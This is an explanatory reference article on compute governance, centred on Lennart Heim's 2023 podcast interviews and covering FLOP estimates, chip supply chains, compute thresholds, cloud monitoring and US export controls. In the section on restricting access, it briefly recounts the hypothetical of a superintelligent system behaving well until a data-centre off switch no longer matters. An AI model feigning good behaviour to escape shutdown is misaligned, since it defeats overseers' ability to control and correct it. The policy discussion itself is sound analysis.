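# Lennart Heim on the FLI podcast: compute as a means of governing AI

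## What did Heim's FLI interview cover, and what is compute?

Compute governance is the use of computing hardware to steer artificial intelligence (AI). Companies train the leading AI models on many thousands of specialised chips that run for weeks or months, so a government that knows who holds those chips, or decides who may hold them, gains some influence over who builds such models and on what terms. Lennart Heim, a computer engineer, has written about the idea since 2021. In the spring of 2023 he discussed the case for compute governance on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from powerful technologies. He was then a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an organisation that studies AI policy.

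### The interview

FLI published the episode, Future of Life Institute's *Lennart Heim on Compute Governance* (2023), on 6 April 2023, with Gus Docker as host. In the podcast feed the Future of Life Institute recording lasts 50 minutes and 25 seconds, in these chapters:

| Chapter | Starts at | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 0:00 | 0:37 |
| AI risk | 0:37 | 2:56 |
| Why focus on compute? | 3:33 | 7:54 |
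| Monitoring compute | 11:27 | 9:03 |
| Restricting compute | 20:30 | 6:24 |
| Subsidising compute | 26:54 | 7:06 |
| Compute as a bottleneck | 34:00 | 4:41 |
| US and China | 38:41 | 3:33 |
| Unintended consequences | 42:14 | 4:36 |
| Will AI be like nuclear energy? | 46:50 | 3:35 |

Close to half of the recording, more than 22 minutes, is about monitoring, restricting and subsidising compute. Heim's reading list for newcomers, *Transformative AI and Compute*, groups the policy options in nearly the same way, by whether a government monitors compute, restricts access to it or promotes access to it.

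A week earlier, on 30 March, FLI had released a companion episode, *Lennart Heim on the AI Triad* (2023), about how far research on AI hardware allows people to predict AI progress. Its chapters cover chip production, whether training data could run out, the history of AI training in three eras, the next kind of chip, and how suddenly AI might take off.

FLI's pages for the two episodes have no transcript. The fullest record of Heim's views at the time is a three-hour interview, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (2023), which Wiblin and Harris published that June for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. His papers, talks and reading list supplement it.

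Heim later moved to RAND, an American policy research institute, where he led the compute team. He also taught policy analysis at RAND's graduate school, according to GovAI's profile *Lennart Heim*. By May 2026 he had left RAND and was researching semiconductors and AI policy independently.

### Compute, FLOP and AI chips

In this field, "compute" can mean either the hardware used to develop and run AI systems or the amount of calculation that hardware performs. Heim admitted in the Wiblin and Harris interview that nobody had really settled on a definition. He usually means the hardware.

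The unit for an amount of calculation is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one arithmetic step, such as adding or dividing two numbers. The speed of a chip is a different quantity, FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and the two relate as a distance does to a speed. Heim said he had been fighting with newspapers that mixed them up. An example with round numbers shows why it matters. Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023. A company runs 10,000 of them for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) and gets 40 per cent of their top speed in practice. The total is

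10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Half as many chips would reach the same total in 200 days. A rule about FLOP therefore limits the size of a project, while a rule about FLOP/s limits the equipment. A developer can partly make up for slower equipment by running it longer.

Chips process short numbers (8 binary digits, say) faster than long ones (64 digits), and AI developers have moved towards shorter numbers. Two chip speeds are therefore comparable only if they refer to numbers of the same length.

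An AI chip is a processor specialised for the calculations of AI. A laptop's main processor, the CPU, can handle almost any task. A graphics processing unit (GPU) carries out the same simple operation on many numbers at once. Engineers designed GPUs to draw video games, and around 2010 to 2012 researchers began to use them to train neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Chipmakers have since added so many features for AI that Heim thinks "GPU" is no longer a fair name. He prefers "AI chip" or "AI accelerator", which also covers Google's own design, the TPU. According to a 2020 report that Heim cites in his reading list, AI chips are ten to a thousand times as fast as CPUs for machine learning.

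Heim was talking in 2023 about data-centre processors, not the chips in phones. Each processor draws about 500 watts and needs active cooling. He guessed that these processors made up less than 1 per cent of all chips but a larger share of the world's computing power, because each is so fast.

### Data centres, training and inference

No single chip can train a leading model, so developers link thousands of them into a cluster that works as one machine. The links matter almost as much as the chips. Heim explained to Wiblin that the chips have to sit close together because they exchange data constantly and the fast cables can only be so long. Clusters are therefore housed in data centres, which consist of one or more buildings with the power supply and cooling they need.

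Most AI developers rent computing power over the internet from a compute provider, also called a cloud provider. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate this market outside China, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 report by Sastry, Heim and 17 colleagues. The report also found that most major developers of large models were either subsidiaries of these companies or had partnerships with them.

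Heim estimated in 2023 that fewer than ten data centres in the world could train a GPT-4-class model. Data centres have grown a great deal since. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of statistics from a research group that Heim co-founded, lists SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest known AI data centre in November 2026, with computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips.

Developers use this hardware to train models and then to run them, which is called inference. In training, the computer processes a vast body of text, images or other data and adjusts the model's parameters until the model performs well. In inference, the finished model does a task, such as answering a question. One training run needs far more compute than one answer, but a popular model gives billions of answers, and Sastry and colleagues judged that inference already used most of the world's AI compute.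 The estimates behind that judgement date from 2021 and 2022 and range from 60 per cent at Google to 90 per cent at Amazon's cloud business. So a rule on training compute, the kind Heim discussed most in 2023, covers the making of powerful models but leaves out most AI computing.

### The AI triad

To explain why he singles out compute, Heim starts from a common way of dividing up what goes into an AI model. Ben Buchanan named it the AI triad in 2020 in *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The three components are data, algorithms and computing power, and the paper illustrates them with GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator of that year. The data were almost a trillion words, which the engineers filtered down to about 540 gigabytes. The algorithm was a method for predicting the next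 word, with about 175 billion parameters for the machine to learn. The computing power came from high-performance computers that ran for days.

Heim describes the triad as a production function, an economics term for how a process's inputs relate to its outputs. The inputs are data, algorithms and compute, and the output is a trained model with certain capabilities. "If we can govern inputs," he told Wiblin, "we can govern the production of these AI models."

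Wiblin asked whether talent should count as a fourth input. Heim called it a secondary one, since skilled people improve the algorithms, gather the data and build and run the hardware. Sastry and colleagues also treat human capital as feeding the other three inputs. This scheme can hide how much people contribute. Sastry and colleagues note that the researchers who invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used about as much data and compute as others had before them. Heim's scheme counts the transformer as progress in algorithms, which a government that monitored only chips would not have foreseen.

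The inputs also depend on each other. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six FLOP per parameter for every word fragment in the data, or about 10¹² FLOP per fragment for a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. Doubling either the data or the parameters doubles the compute required, so compute is a rough measure of the whole training effort.

### Scaling laws and the growth of training compute

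Heim's argument needs one more step, from the amount of compute to the ability of the model. Scaling laws supply it. These are regularities that researchers have observed in experiments: when developers put more compute, data and parameters into training, the model's errors at its training task fall by a predictable amount. The usual form is a power law,

L = a × C^(−b),

where L is the error, C the training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to their results. If b is 0.05, for example, each doubling of compute cuts the error by about 3.4 per cent, and a tenfold increase cuts it by about 11 per cent. Equal improvements therefore require multiplying the compute again and again, and a company that wants steady progress from scale has to let its spending grow exponentially.

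Scaling laws have limits that matter for policy. They describe performance on the training task, such as predicting the next word, and nobody can tell from a small fall in error which new skills a model will have. Estimates of how best to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more data have also changed. In 2022, DeepMind researchers revised the answer given in a 2020 OpenAI paper, and Heim summarises their result as showing that data matters more than the earlier paper had found.

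Developers acted on these regularities. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a short summary of the 2024 report, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues write that the compute behind leading AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. That is about 28 doublings, or one every five and a half months. In 2023 Heim usually said that compute doubled every six months, or quadrupled each year. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That is a fourfold increase over four years, compared with a 256-fold increase at Heim's six-month doubling rate.

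Better chips alone cannot produce growth like that. For the period since 2010 Epoch AI attributes most of it to higher spending.

Heim thought the trend deserved policy attention for two reasons. First, laws and institutions do not adapt at an exponential pace. In a talk he used to give, he showed a line going exponentially upwards and argued that any such growth needs careful management, even when the thing growing is good. Second, if the most capable models are the ones trained with the most compute, and only a few organisations can afford that much, then whoever can grant or withhold compute has some control over those models. Heim told Wiblin that this second argument would fail if a new algorithm let everyone train a GPT-4 on a smartphone.

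The growth has not slowed since. By Epoch AI's figures of November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models, meaning the most advanced ones, has grown fivefold a year since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months. The uncertainty range is Epoch AI's fourfold to sixfold, so Heim's figure from 2023 sits at its lower edge. (The two series also differ in what they count, since Heim's covered notable AI models of every kind since 2010.)

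It is less clear whether the pace can last. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018, but Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months. Frontier developers should reach that limit around 2027. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is also growing only about 2.5-fold a year, half the rate for training compute. If both rates held, the largest training runs would use a growing share of the world's AI chips, which cannot continue indefinitely. Epoch AI nevertheless expects the main trends to continue through 2030.

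### What Heim claimed for compute in 2023

Heim's claim was fairly modest given these numbers. He called compute "an interesting governance node", a point at which a government can step in, but said it was not sufficient by itself and policymakers would always have to combine it with other measures. Compute is attractive in practice because people can count chips and keep them from someone, which is much harder to do with data or algorithms.

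Heim also repeatedly called compute a blunt tool for governing AI, because taking chips away from a reckless developer stops any harmless work the developer would have done with them too. Wiblin had sorted the dangers of AI into three groups: models whose goals conflict with those of their makers, people who misuse models, and a general speeding-up of history that institutions cannot keep pace with. Heim declined to choose among them, saying that taking chips away from a reckless developer helps somewhat with all three.

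Heim and colleagues later gave another reason for caution. Controls on compute mostly act before anyone has done harm, whereas most regulation imposes penalties afterwards. They thought advance control was appropriate where the damage would be too large for anyone to compensate, as with a catastrophe or a threat to national security. For much else, they preferred rules that penalise harm after it happens.

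When Heim assessed policy proposals in 2023, he asked, among other things, whether a government could start gently and tighten the rules as AI systems became more capable. Control over chips might, for example, support a licensing scheme, in which a company could get the chips to train a frontier model only if it held a licence and followed good safety practice. Controlling the chips would help enforce the licence, but somebody would still have to write the safety conditions and check the models against them.

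## Why is compute easier to measure and withhold than data or algorithms?

To run such a licensing scheme, a government has to know roughly how much compute each developer has and be able to keep chips from a developer that breaks the rules. Heim argues that both are feasible because of how chips differ from data and algorithms.

### Copying, counting and excluding

An algorithm is written as computer code, which anyone who gets into the right machine can copy in seconds. Data take longer to copy because there is so much of them, but a rival seldom needs to steal them. Wiblin pointed out in the Wiblin and Harris interview that other people can download all of Wikipedia too. Copying an algorithm or a dataset also leaves the owner with the original.

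A chip is an object that someone has to make, ship and plug in. While one user's calculation fully occupies it, nobody else can use it. Heim calls this property excludability, meaning that it is possible to stop people from having or using something.

Sastry and colleagues class trained models with data and algorithms, because a finished model is also a file that people can share. This limits what a government can achieve by withholding chips before training. Once the developer has published the model, or a thief has copied it, other people can run it on far fewer chips than it took to train.

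The other main property of compute that Heim identifies is that it can be quantified. Data is harder to measure. A company may know it has 700 gigabytes of text, but text from Wikipedia is worth more to a developer than the same amount from Reddit, and researchers have no agreed measure of quality. Some developers train on Wikipedia twice and try to leave out 4chan, an anonymous message board. Algorithms are even harder to quantify because they begin as ideas, though researchers can estimate afterwards how much compute a new method saves.

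The number and speed of a company's chips limit how much calculation it can do in a month. Heim uses this limit as a plausibility check. If a company's account of a training run implies more FLOP than its chips could have performed in the time, the account is wrong.

Withholding AI chips is more effective because they are specialised. Heim estimates that a developer without them would need about 100 times as many ordinary processors, and often more.

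### Who makes the chips

Heim calls excludability and quantifiability "fundamental features" of compute. He describes the small number of suppliers as a "state of affairs", which is convenient for governments but could change. An AI chip goes through three stages:

- **Design.** Engineers decide how the chip will do its arithmetic and how its parts connect. Nvidia, an American company, does this and then pays others to manufacture the result.
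- **Fabrication.** A factory, called a fab, prints the design onto discs of silicon called wafers. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) leads in this work, and Heim put its share of cutting-edge chips at about 90 per cent in 2023. Samsung and Intel are the other important producers.
- **Packaging.** TSMC or another contractor cuts up the wafer and turns the pieces into usable chips, which go back to Nvidia for sale. For AI chips this stage includes attaching stacks of very fast memory, which nearly all come from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

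The supply chain is most concentrated one step before the fabs. Fabs print the smallest transistors with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that do this. Heim says Japanese firms spent billions on the same technology and gave up. Even a stolen machine would be of limited use, because ASML's customers depend on teams of its engineers to keep the equipment running.

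Some stages of the chip supply chain are more concentrated than others. Around the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's chips supplied about 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, with Google's and Amazon's own designs making up much of the rest. TSMC had about 70 per cent of all contract chipmaking revenue in late 2025, according to the market research firm TrendForce. That figure includes older kinds of chip, so it does not show a fall from Heim's 90 per cent. A rule that named only Nvidia would therefore miss a good deal of compute, while one applied at TSMC would also cover most of Nvidia's competitors.

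Heim thought in 2023 that the supply chain was unlikely to change soon because he considered these chips the most complex product people have ever made. China is trying to change it. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet produced working chips. If China succeeds, chips will still be countable, but the countries that now host the suppliers will have less power to withhold them.

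### How many chips does a large training run need?

The calculation at the start of this reference, which went from chips to FLOP, also works in reverse:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds.

Utilisation is the share of the chip's top speed that the developer gets in practice. An H100 performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. At 40 per cent utilisation over 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), each chip contributes about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then takes about 32,500 chips, and a run of 10²⁵ about 3,250. Other assumptions give other answers:

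| Number format | Utilisation | Chips for 10²⁶ FLOP | Chips for 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 30% | 43,300 | 4,330 |
| 16-bit | 40% | 32,500 | 3,250 |
| 16-bit | 50% | 26,000 | 2,600 |
| 8-bit | 40% | 16,200 | 1,620 |

The number format matters most here. An H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so half as many chips can do the same number of operations in the same time. On Nvidia's newer Rubin chips the ratio is 4.4, according to Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). An inspector who knew only the number of Rubin chips and the length of the run could misjudge the number of operations by that factor. Nvidia's data sheets can also cause errors, because the headline speeds for the H100 assume a shortcut that skips zeros and doubles the figure.

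Sastry and colleagues write that computing power can be "easily measured, reported, and verified". That is true of the chips in a building, but it is harder to establish how a company used them. Compute providers do already record how many chips each customer rents and for how long, for billing. Even an estimate that is only right to within a factor of two or four is far better than anything available for data or algorithms.

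Sastry and colleagues add detectability, a property Heim did not list separately in the interview. Outsiders can notice a large cluster by its electricity use. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 32,500 of them use about 23 megawatts, or perhaps 46 with the rest of the servers and the cooling. The larger figure is the average consumption of more than 35,000 American homes, which is hard to hide from a power company. There were also few organisations to watch. Heim guessed in 2023 that fewer than 100 in the world, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months at a time.

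### When the same ability needs less compute

All of this measures the effort that goes into a model, but governments care about what the model can do. As algorithms improve, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues compared models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. Nesov guesses that the methods that became available in 2026 cut it by another factor of three.

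If algorithmic efficiency improves exactly threefold a year, a model that takes 32,500 chips to train today will take about 400 in four years, even if chips don't improve. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed halves every 5 to 14 months, which would leave between about 40 and 3,000 chips. Training would also be harder to detect, because 400 chips use about half a megawatt and would not stand out in an ordinary data centre.

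Heim had a draft report on this problem by June 2023, when 80,000 Hours published his interview with Wiblin. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two consequences of rising efficiency. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that everyone, including the largest spenders, gets more performance from the compute they already have. The largest spenders therefore tend to discover new abilities first, and a government that watches them gets early notice of what will later become common.

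Suppose the leading developer increases its training compute fivefold a year, the recent pace, while algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Another developer has one hundredth of the leader's compute today and never buys more. Better algorithms alone would bring the smaller developer to the leader's current level in a little over four years. By then, the leader's effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) would have grown by a factor of tens of thousands.

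Later research gives the argument some support. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested individual innovations and found that most of the measured gain came from changes that save more compute in larger models, above all the move to transformers. Progress for small models had been much slower than the usual averages suggest, so the figure of 400 chips may be too pessimistic for a regulator.

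But if today's best model could help someone make a biological weapon, the smaller developer's model could do so in four years, however much the leader's model had improved. Pilz, Heim and Brown recommend using the interval to build defences. Heim told Wiblin that the better models of governments and large companies would give defenders a big advantage, and that most people don't want to do harm. He also admitted that he did not have the answers, and said that controlling compute "buys us a couple of more years". His argument about defenders is more convincing for computer security, where a strong model can find a flaw and a company can fix it the same week, than for biology, where a defence may require new vaccines and factories. The paper shows why the largest developers deserve attention first, but not whether four years is long enough for any particular danger.

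### DeepSeek

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Anyone could download it, and it nearly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming about four months after OpenAI first showed o1. On 27 January, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value as investors wondered whether leading AI still needed so many chips.

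Much of the alarm came from DeepSeek's report that V3, the model underneath R1, cost about $5.6 million to train. That figure covered the rental price of the final run but not earlier experiments. DeepSeek had used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for a total of 2.79 million chip-hours. An H800 calculates as fast as an H100, so at 40 per cent utilisation the formula above gives 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion word fragments, so the rule of six FLOP per parameter per fragment gives 3.3 × 10²⁴. The two independent methods agree to within about a fifth, which is good evidence that compute is quantifiable.

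In *The Rise of DeepSeek*, a commentary for RAND that month, Heim replied to the headlines. He thought it was too early to conclude that chip restrictions had failed. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023, and restrictions take time to work because companies keep using the chips they already own. He also noted that DeepSeek's chief executive had called the lack of advanced chips the company's main constraint.

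That answers the claim that compute had stopped mattering. But the spread of abilities in this episode is more awkward for Heim's argument. It was a clear case of the access effect, and others had about four months to prepare.

### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers have made training compute a legal test. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The model's provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The provider may contest the presumption, and the Commission may impose the same duties on the provider of a model below the threshold.

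California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts later rounds of training as well as the first. Developers of models above the threshold must publish safety information and report critical incidents, and the heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

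Heim defends compute thresholds in a limited role. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that training compute is an imperfect proxy but the best available first filter, because it correlates with ability and risk, developers can calculate it before training starts, and outsiders can check it. They propose that crossing a threshold should lead to notification and testing, and that the test results should determine which precautions the developer has to take.

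Testing can clear a harmless model that the filter caught by mistake, but nobody tests a dangerous model that the filter let through. Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, concentrated on such missed models in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She concluded that thresholds as governments had written them were shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She cited Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter model that outperformed BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model from two years earlier. She proposed adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

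Three techniques have strengthened her case since:

- **Distillation** trains a small model on the answers of a large one. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, to pass some of R1's skill at reasoning to much smaller models. The large model's training compute does not appear in the small model's total.
- **Reinforcement learning** lets a model attempt tasks and adjusts it according to how well it did. DeepSeek reported about 147,000 chip-hours for turning V3 into R1, around 5 per cent of what V3 itself had needed. A large gain in ability barely moved the count.
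- **Heavy inference** gives a finished model more time, or more attempts, for each question. The model then performs better with no additional training compute at all.

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and in many cases considerably less. The total included reinforcement learning, as backslashN noted. California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP was meant to pick out the most powerful models, but it now misses several of them. Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's wording leaves room for its largest models to have used more, which would keep the company covered by California's law. The European threshold is ten times lower and would still catch a model of, say, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

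California may already be moving away from a cut-off by size. The state's advisers recommend baseline standards that all AI companies must follow, with independent testing throughout training and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 18 November 2026).

### Limits by perplexity

OpenAI has suggested measuring the model rather than the effort put into building it. In November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development with perplexity as a shared metric (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how capable AI may become, with safeguards required before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits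 on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Perplexity expresses how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If L is the average error per word fragment, the same quantity that appears in scaling laws, then

perplexity = e^L.

A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely fragments of text. Developers measure it after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. A limit on perplexity partly addresses the efficiency problem, because a company that needs only a third of the compute to achieve the same perplexity still reaches the limit at the same point.

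Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. He considers the metric an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. The metric ignores reinforcement learning, where models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, among other things. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports two other problems that Anthropic raised. A limit on pretraining would give companies an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, and they could use the intervening time to find better ways to train models.

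OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining error, so a perplexity limit would have treated them the same. But Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

Perplexity also lacks the advantage that first drew Heim to compute, which is that an outsider can estimate training compute from chips, electricity and time without seeing the model. Checking a perplexity figure requires running the model on text outside its training data, and two companies' results are comparable only if both use the same text.

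## How can rules on compute be enforced, and what gets in the way?

The Future of Life Institute episode covers three policy options: monitoring, restricting and subsidising compute. These roughly match three abilities that Sastry and colleagues think compute can give a government, namely visibility, enforcement and allocation. Monitoring provides visibility, and a subsidy is a form of allocation. Restriction is enforcement when a government cuts off compute to a developer that broke a rule, and allocation when it refuses chips to a whole country in advance.

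### Monitoring

In the Wiblin and Harris interview, Heim said he wanted, "to some degree", a registry of everyone with more than 5,000 AI chips, and some knowledge of who was using large numbers of them and perhaps for what. At 40 per cent utilisation, 5,000 H100s reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold, in about two months. Heim expected the scheme to start voluntarily. Compute providers could enforce it later, so a government would deal with a few large companies instead of every AI developer.

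A provider's billing records show how many chips a customer used and for how long, which limits how large a model the customer could have trained. They do not show whether the customer trained one large model or ten small ones, or only ran a finished model. Heim, Fist and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that providers could probably narrow this down with technical data they already hold. For example, a cluster running a finished model needs constant internet traffic to serve its users, while a training cluster mostly reads data stored on site.

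Without access to the customer's code and data, providers cannot currently find out what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. A safety licence would cover these matters. Billing records can show that a developer needed a licence, but they provide very little evidence of whether it met the conditions.

Heim and colleagues give providers four roles:

- **Securer:** protecting models and data centres from theft and attack.
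- **Record keeper:** storing basic information about who used how much compute.
- **Verifier:** checking customers' identities and the size of the projects they report.
- **Enforcer:** refusing or ending service when a customer breaks the rules.

Governments already use companies to enforce rules. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse boarding, and banks keep records to help stop money laundering. The comparison is weaker for the largest AI developers because they have close ties to compute providers, so a provider would often be reporting on itself or on a major customer. Heim and colleagues want the duties to cover providers' internal use as well, but somebody outside the company would have to check compliance.

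The United States began to build such a system in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to make providers identify foreign customers and report those training very large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Customers may object to a provider looking at their work at all. Heim acknowledged that the cloud business depends on providers not looking. Netflix rents computers from Amazon, a direct competitor in video, because it trusts that Amazon can't see what it does with them. Providers can count chips and hours without breaking that trust, and the legal problems start with deeper inspection. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, finds serious constitutional concerns when a scheme requires access to encrypted user data or forces providers to build ways of decrypting it. She bases this on the Fourth Amendment, which limits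 searches, and the First, which protects speech.

Even simple reports carry a risk, more to trade secrets than to personal privacy. A regulator that knew the size of every large training run would be an obvious target for spies, and Sastry and colleagues point out that staff who moved between the regulator and a company could take secrets with them.

Wiblin raised a broader objection that chips are in everything, so rules on compute could affect many harmless users. Heim replied that he meant only the chips in AI data centres and was not interested in people who own one GPU, or even hundreds. According to Sastry and colleagues, data-centre AI chips made up under 1 per cent of high-end chips in 2022 and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips made that year. Heim's answer is a good one as long as dangerous models need thousands of specialised chips. It would be weaker if developers learned to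 train on large numbers of linked gaming cards, or if falling compute needs led regulators to lower the threshold.

### Restricting access

It matters a great deal whether a user owns the chips or rents them. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a submission to the Commerce Department, compared the two:

| What a government wants to control | Chips shipped abroad | Compute rented remotely |
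|---|---|---|
| Which country has access | First destination only | Yes, if the provider checks its customers |
| Who uses it | First buyer only | Yes, throughout the rental |
| What it is used for | No | Partly, from the amount used |
| Ending the use | No | Yes, at any time |

A customer who rents computing power loses it if the provider closes the account. The customer keeps any saved files but can't continue the training run. But the owner of a shipped chip can keep using it for years, whatever the exporting government decides.

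Heim thought control over compute could also be useful after training. If someone were running a disinformation campaign with an AI model, the police could contact the provider directly and get the model switched off the same day, without waiting for lawyers. He also wanted data centres to have a "big red off switch", though he admitted no operator would like it, because operators compete on how rarely their machines go down. Wiblin pointed out that a superintelligent system with goals of its own would anticipate this and behave well until the switch no longer mattered. Switching off a data centre also doesn't stop people from running a model elsewhere if they have downloaded it.

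In 2023, Chinese companies could legally rent controlled American chips, and Heim and Egan advised against banning this entirely. They thought a blanket ban would drive customers to less regulated countries, encourage China to develop its own chips, and deprive the United States of business and information. They recommended identity checks on large users and a ban on specific organisations of concern. The government could widen that ban quickly if a new model proved dangerous. The United States has since gone further than they recommended.

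### US export controls since 2022

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Heim explained that the two restrictions depend on each other, since refusing to sell chips achieves little if the buyer can make its own. The US government cited China's military use of AI and its use of computer vision against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority.

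The chip rule required a licence only for chips that reached limits on both calculating speed and interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The bandwidth limit was 600 gigabytes per second. Officials were worried about supercomputers, where thousands of chips have to communicate quickly. A limit on calculating speed alone would also have covered gaming cards and, Heim thought, perhaps a MacBook within five years.

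Nvidia's A100 had a bandwidth of exactly 600. The company made a version for China, the A800, with the same calculating speed but a bandwidth of 400. It later modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800, the chip DeepSeek used. Heim estimated that the slower connections made training only 10 to 30 per cent less efficient, which a determined company would accept. He thought the penalty should perhaps be tenfold or more.

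In October 2023 the department dropped the bandwidth test. It now measures a chip by total processing performance (TPP), which is

TPP = speed in trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits.

An H100 working on 16-bit numbers has a total processing performance (TPP) of 990 × 16, or about 15,800. The main limit is 4,800, and a lower limit applies to chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. The A800 and H800 were both over the main limit. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,400 but very fast memory, so it is poor for training and quite good for inference.

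Heim expected the controls to become more effective with time. If the best chips double in speed, a company limited to old ones needs twice as many to keep up, and twice as many again if its rivals also double the size of their clusters. But this works only if the government keeps blocking sales of newer chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would refuse applications to sell China chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, and began to consider them case by case. The H200 calculates as fast as an H100 and nearly seven times as fast as the H20. Sellers still need a licence, so US policy at the end of 2026 allows some supervised sales, and its strictness depends on how many licences officials grant.

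### Closing the remote-access gap

The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for a bill to bring remote access under export control law. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, has since acted under existing powers with a rule that took effect on 19 November. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that the data centre will supply a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

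"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP at one data centre or across several that work as one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). At 15,800 TPP each, that is about 760 H100s. DeepSeek would have needed five months to train V3 on that many, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than ten years. The threshold is well below what frontier training requires, and it will affect many companies far from the frontier. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers.

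The rule also partly makes up for the weakness Heim and Egan list for shipped chips in their table. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after it has received its chips, it needs a licence at that point. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The United States can't turn off chips in another country, so the main penalty is the loss of future supplies.

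The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees an unacceptable risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in those five countries if the required reports are filed. The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have sorted the world into tiers for chip licences. The government had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

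Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule on remote access, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledges in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). (By executive order, the bureau now writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations said in Stan (2026), *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

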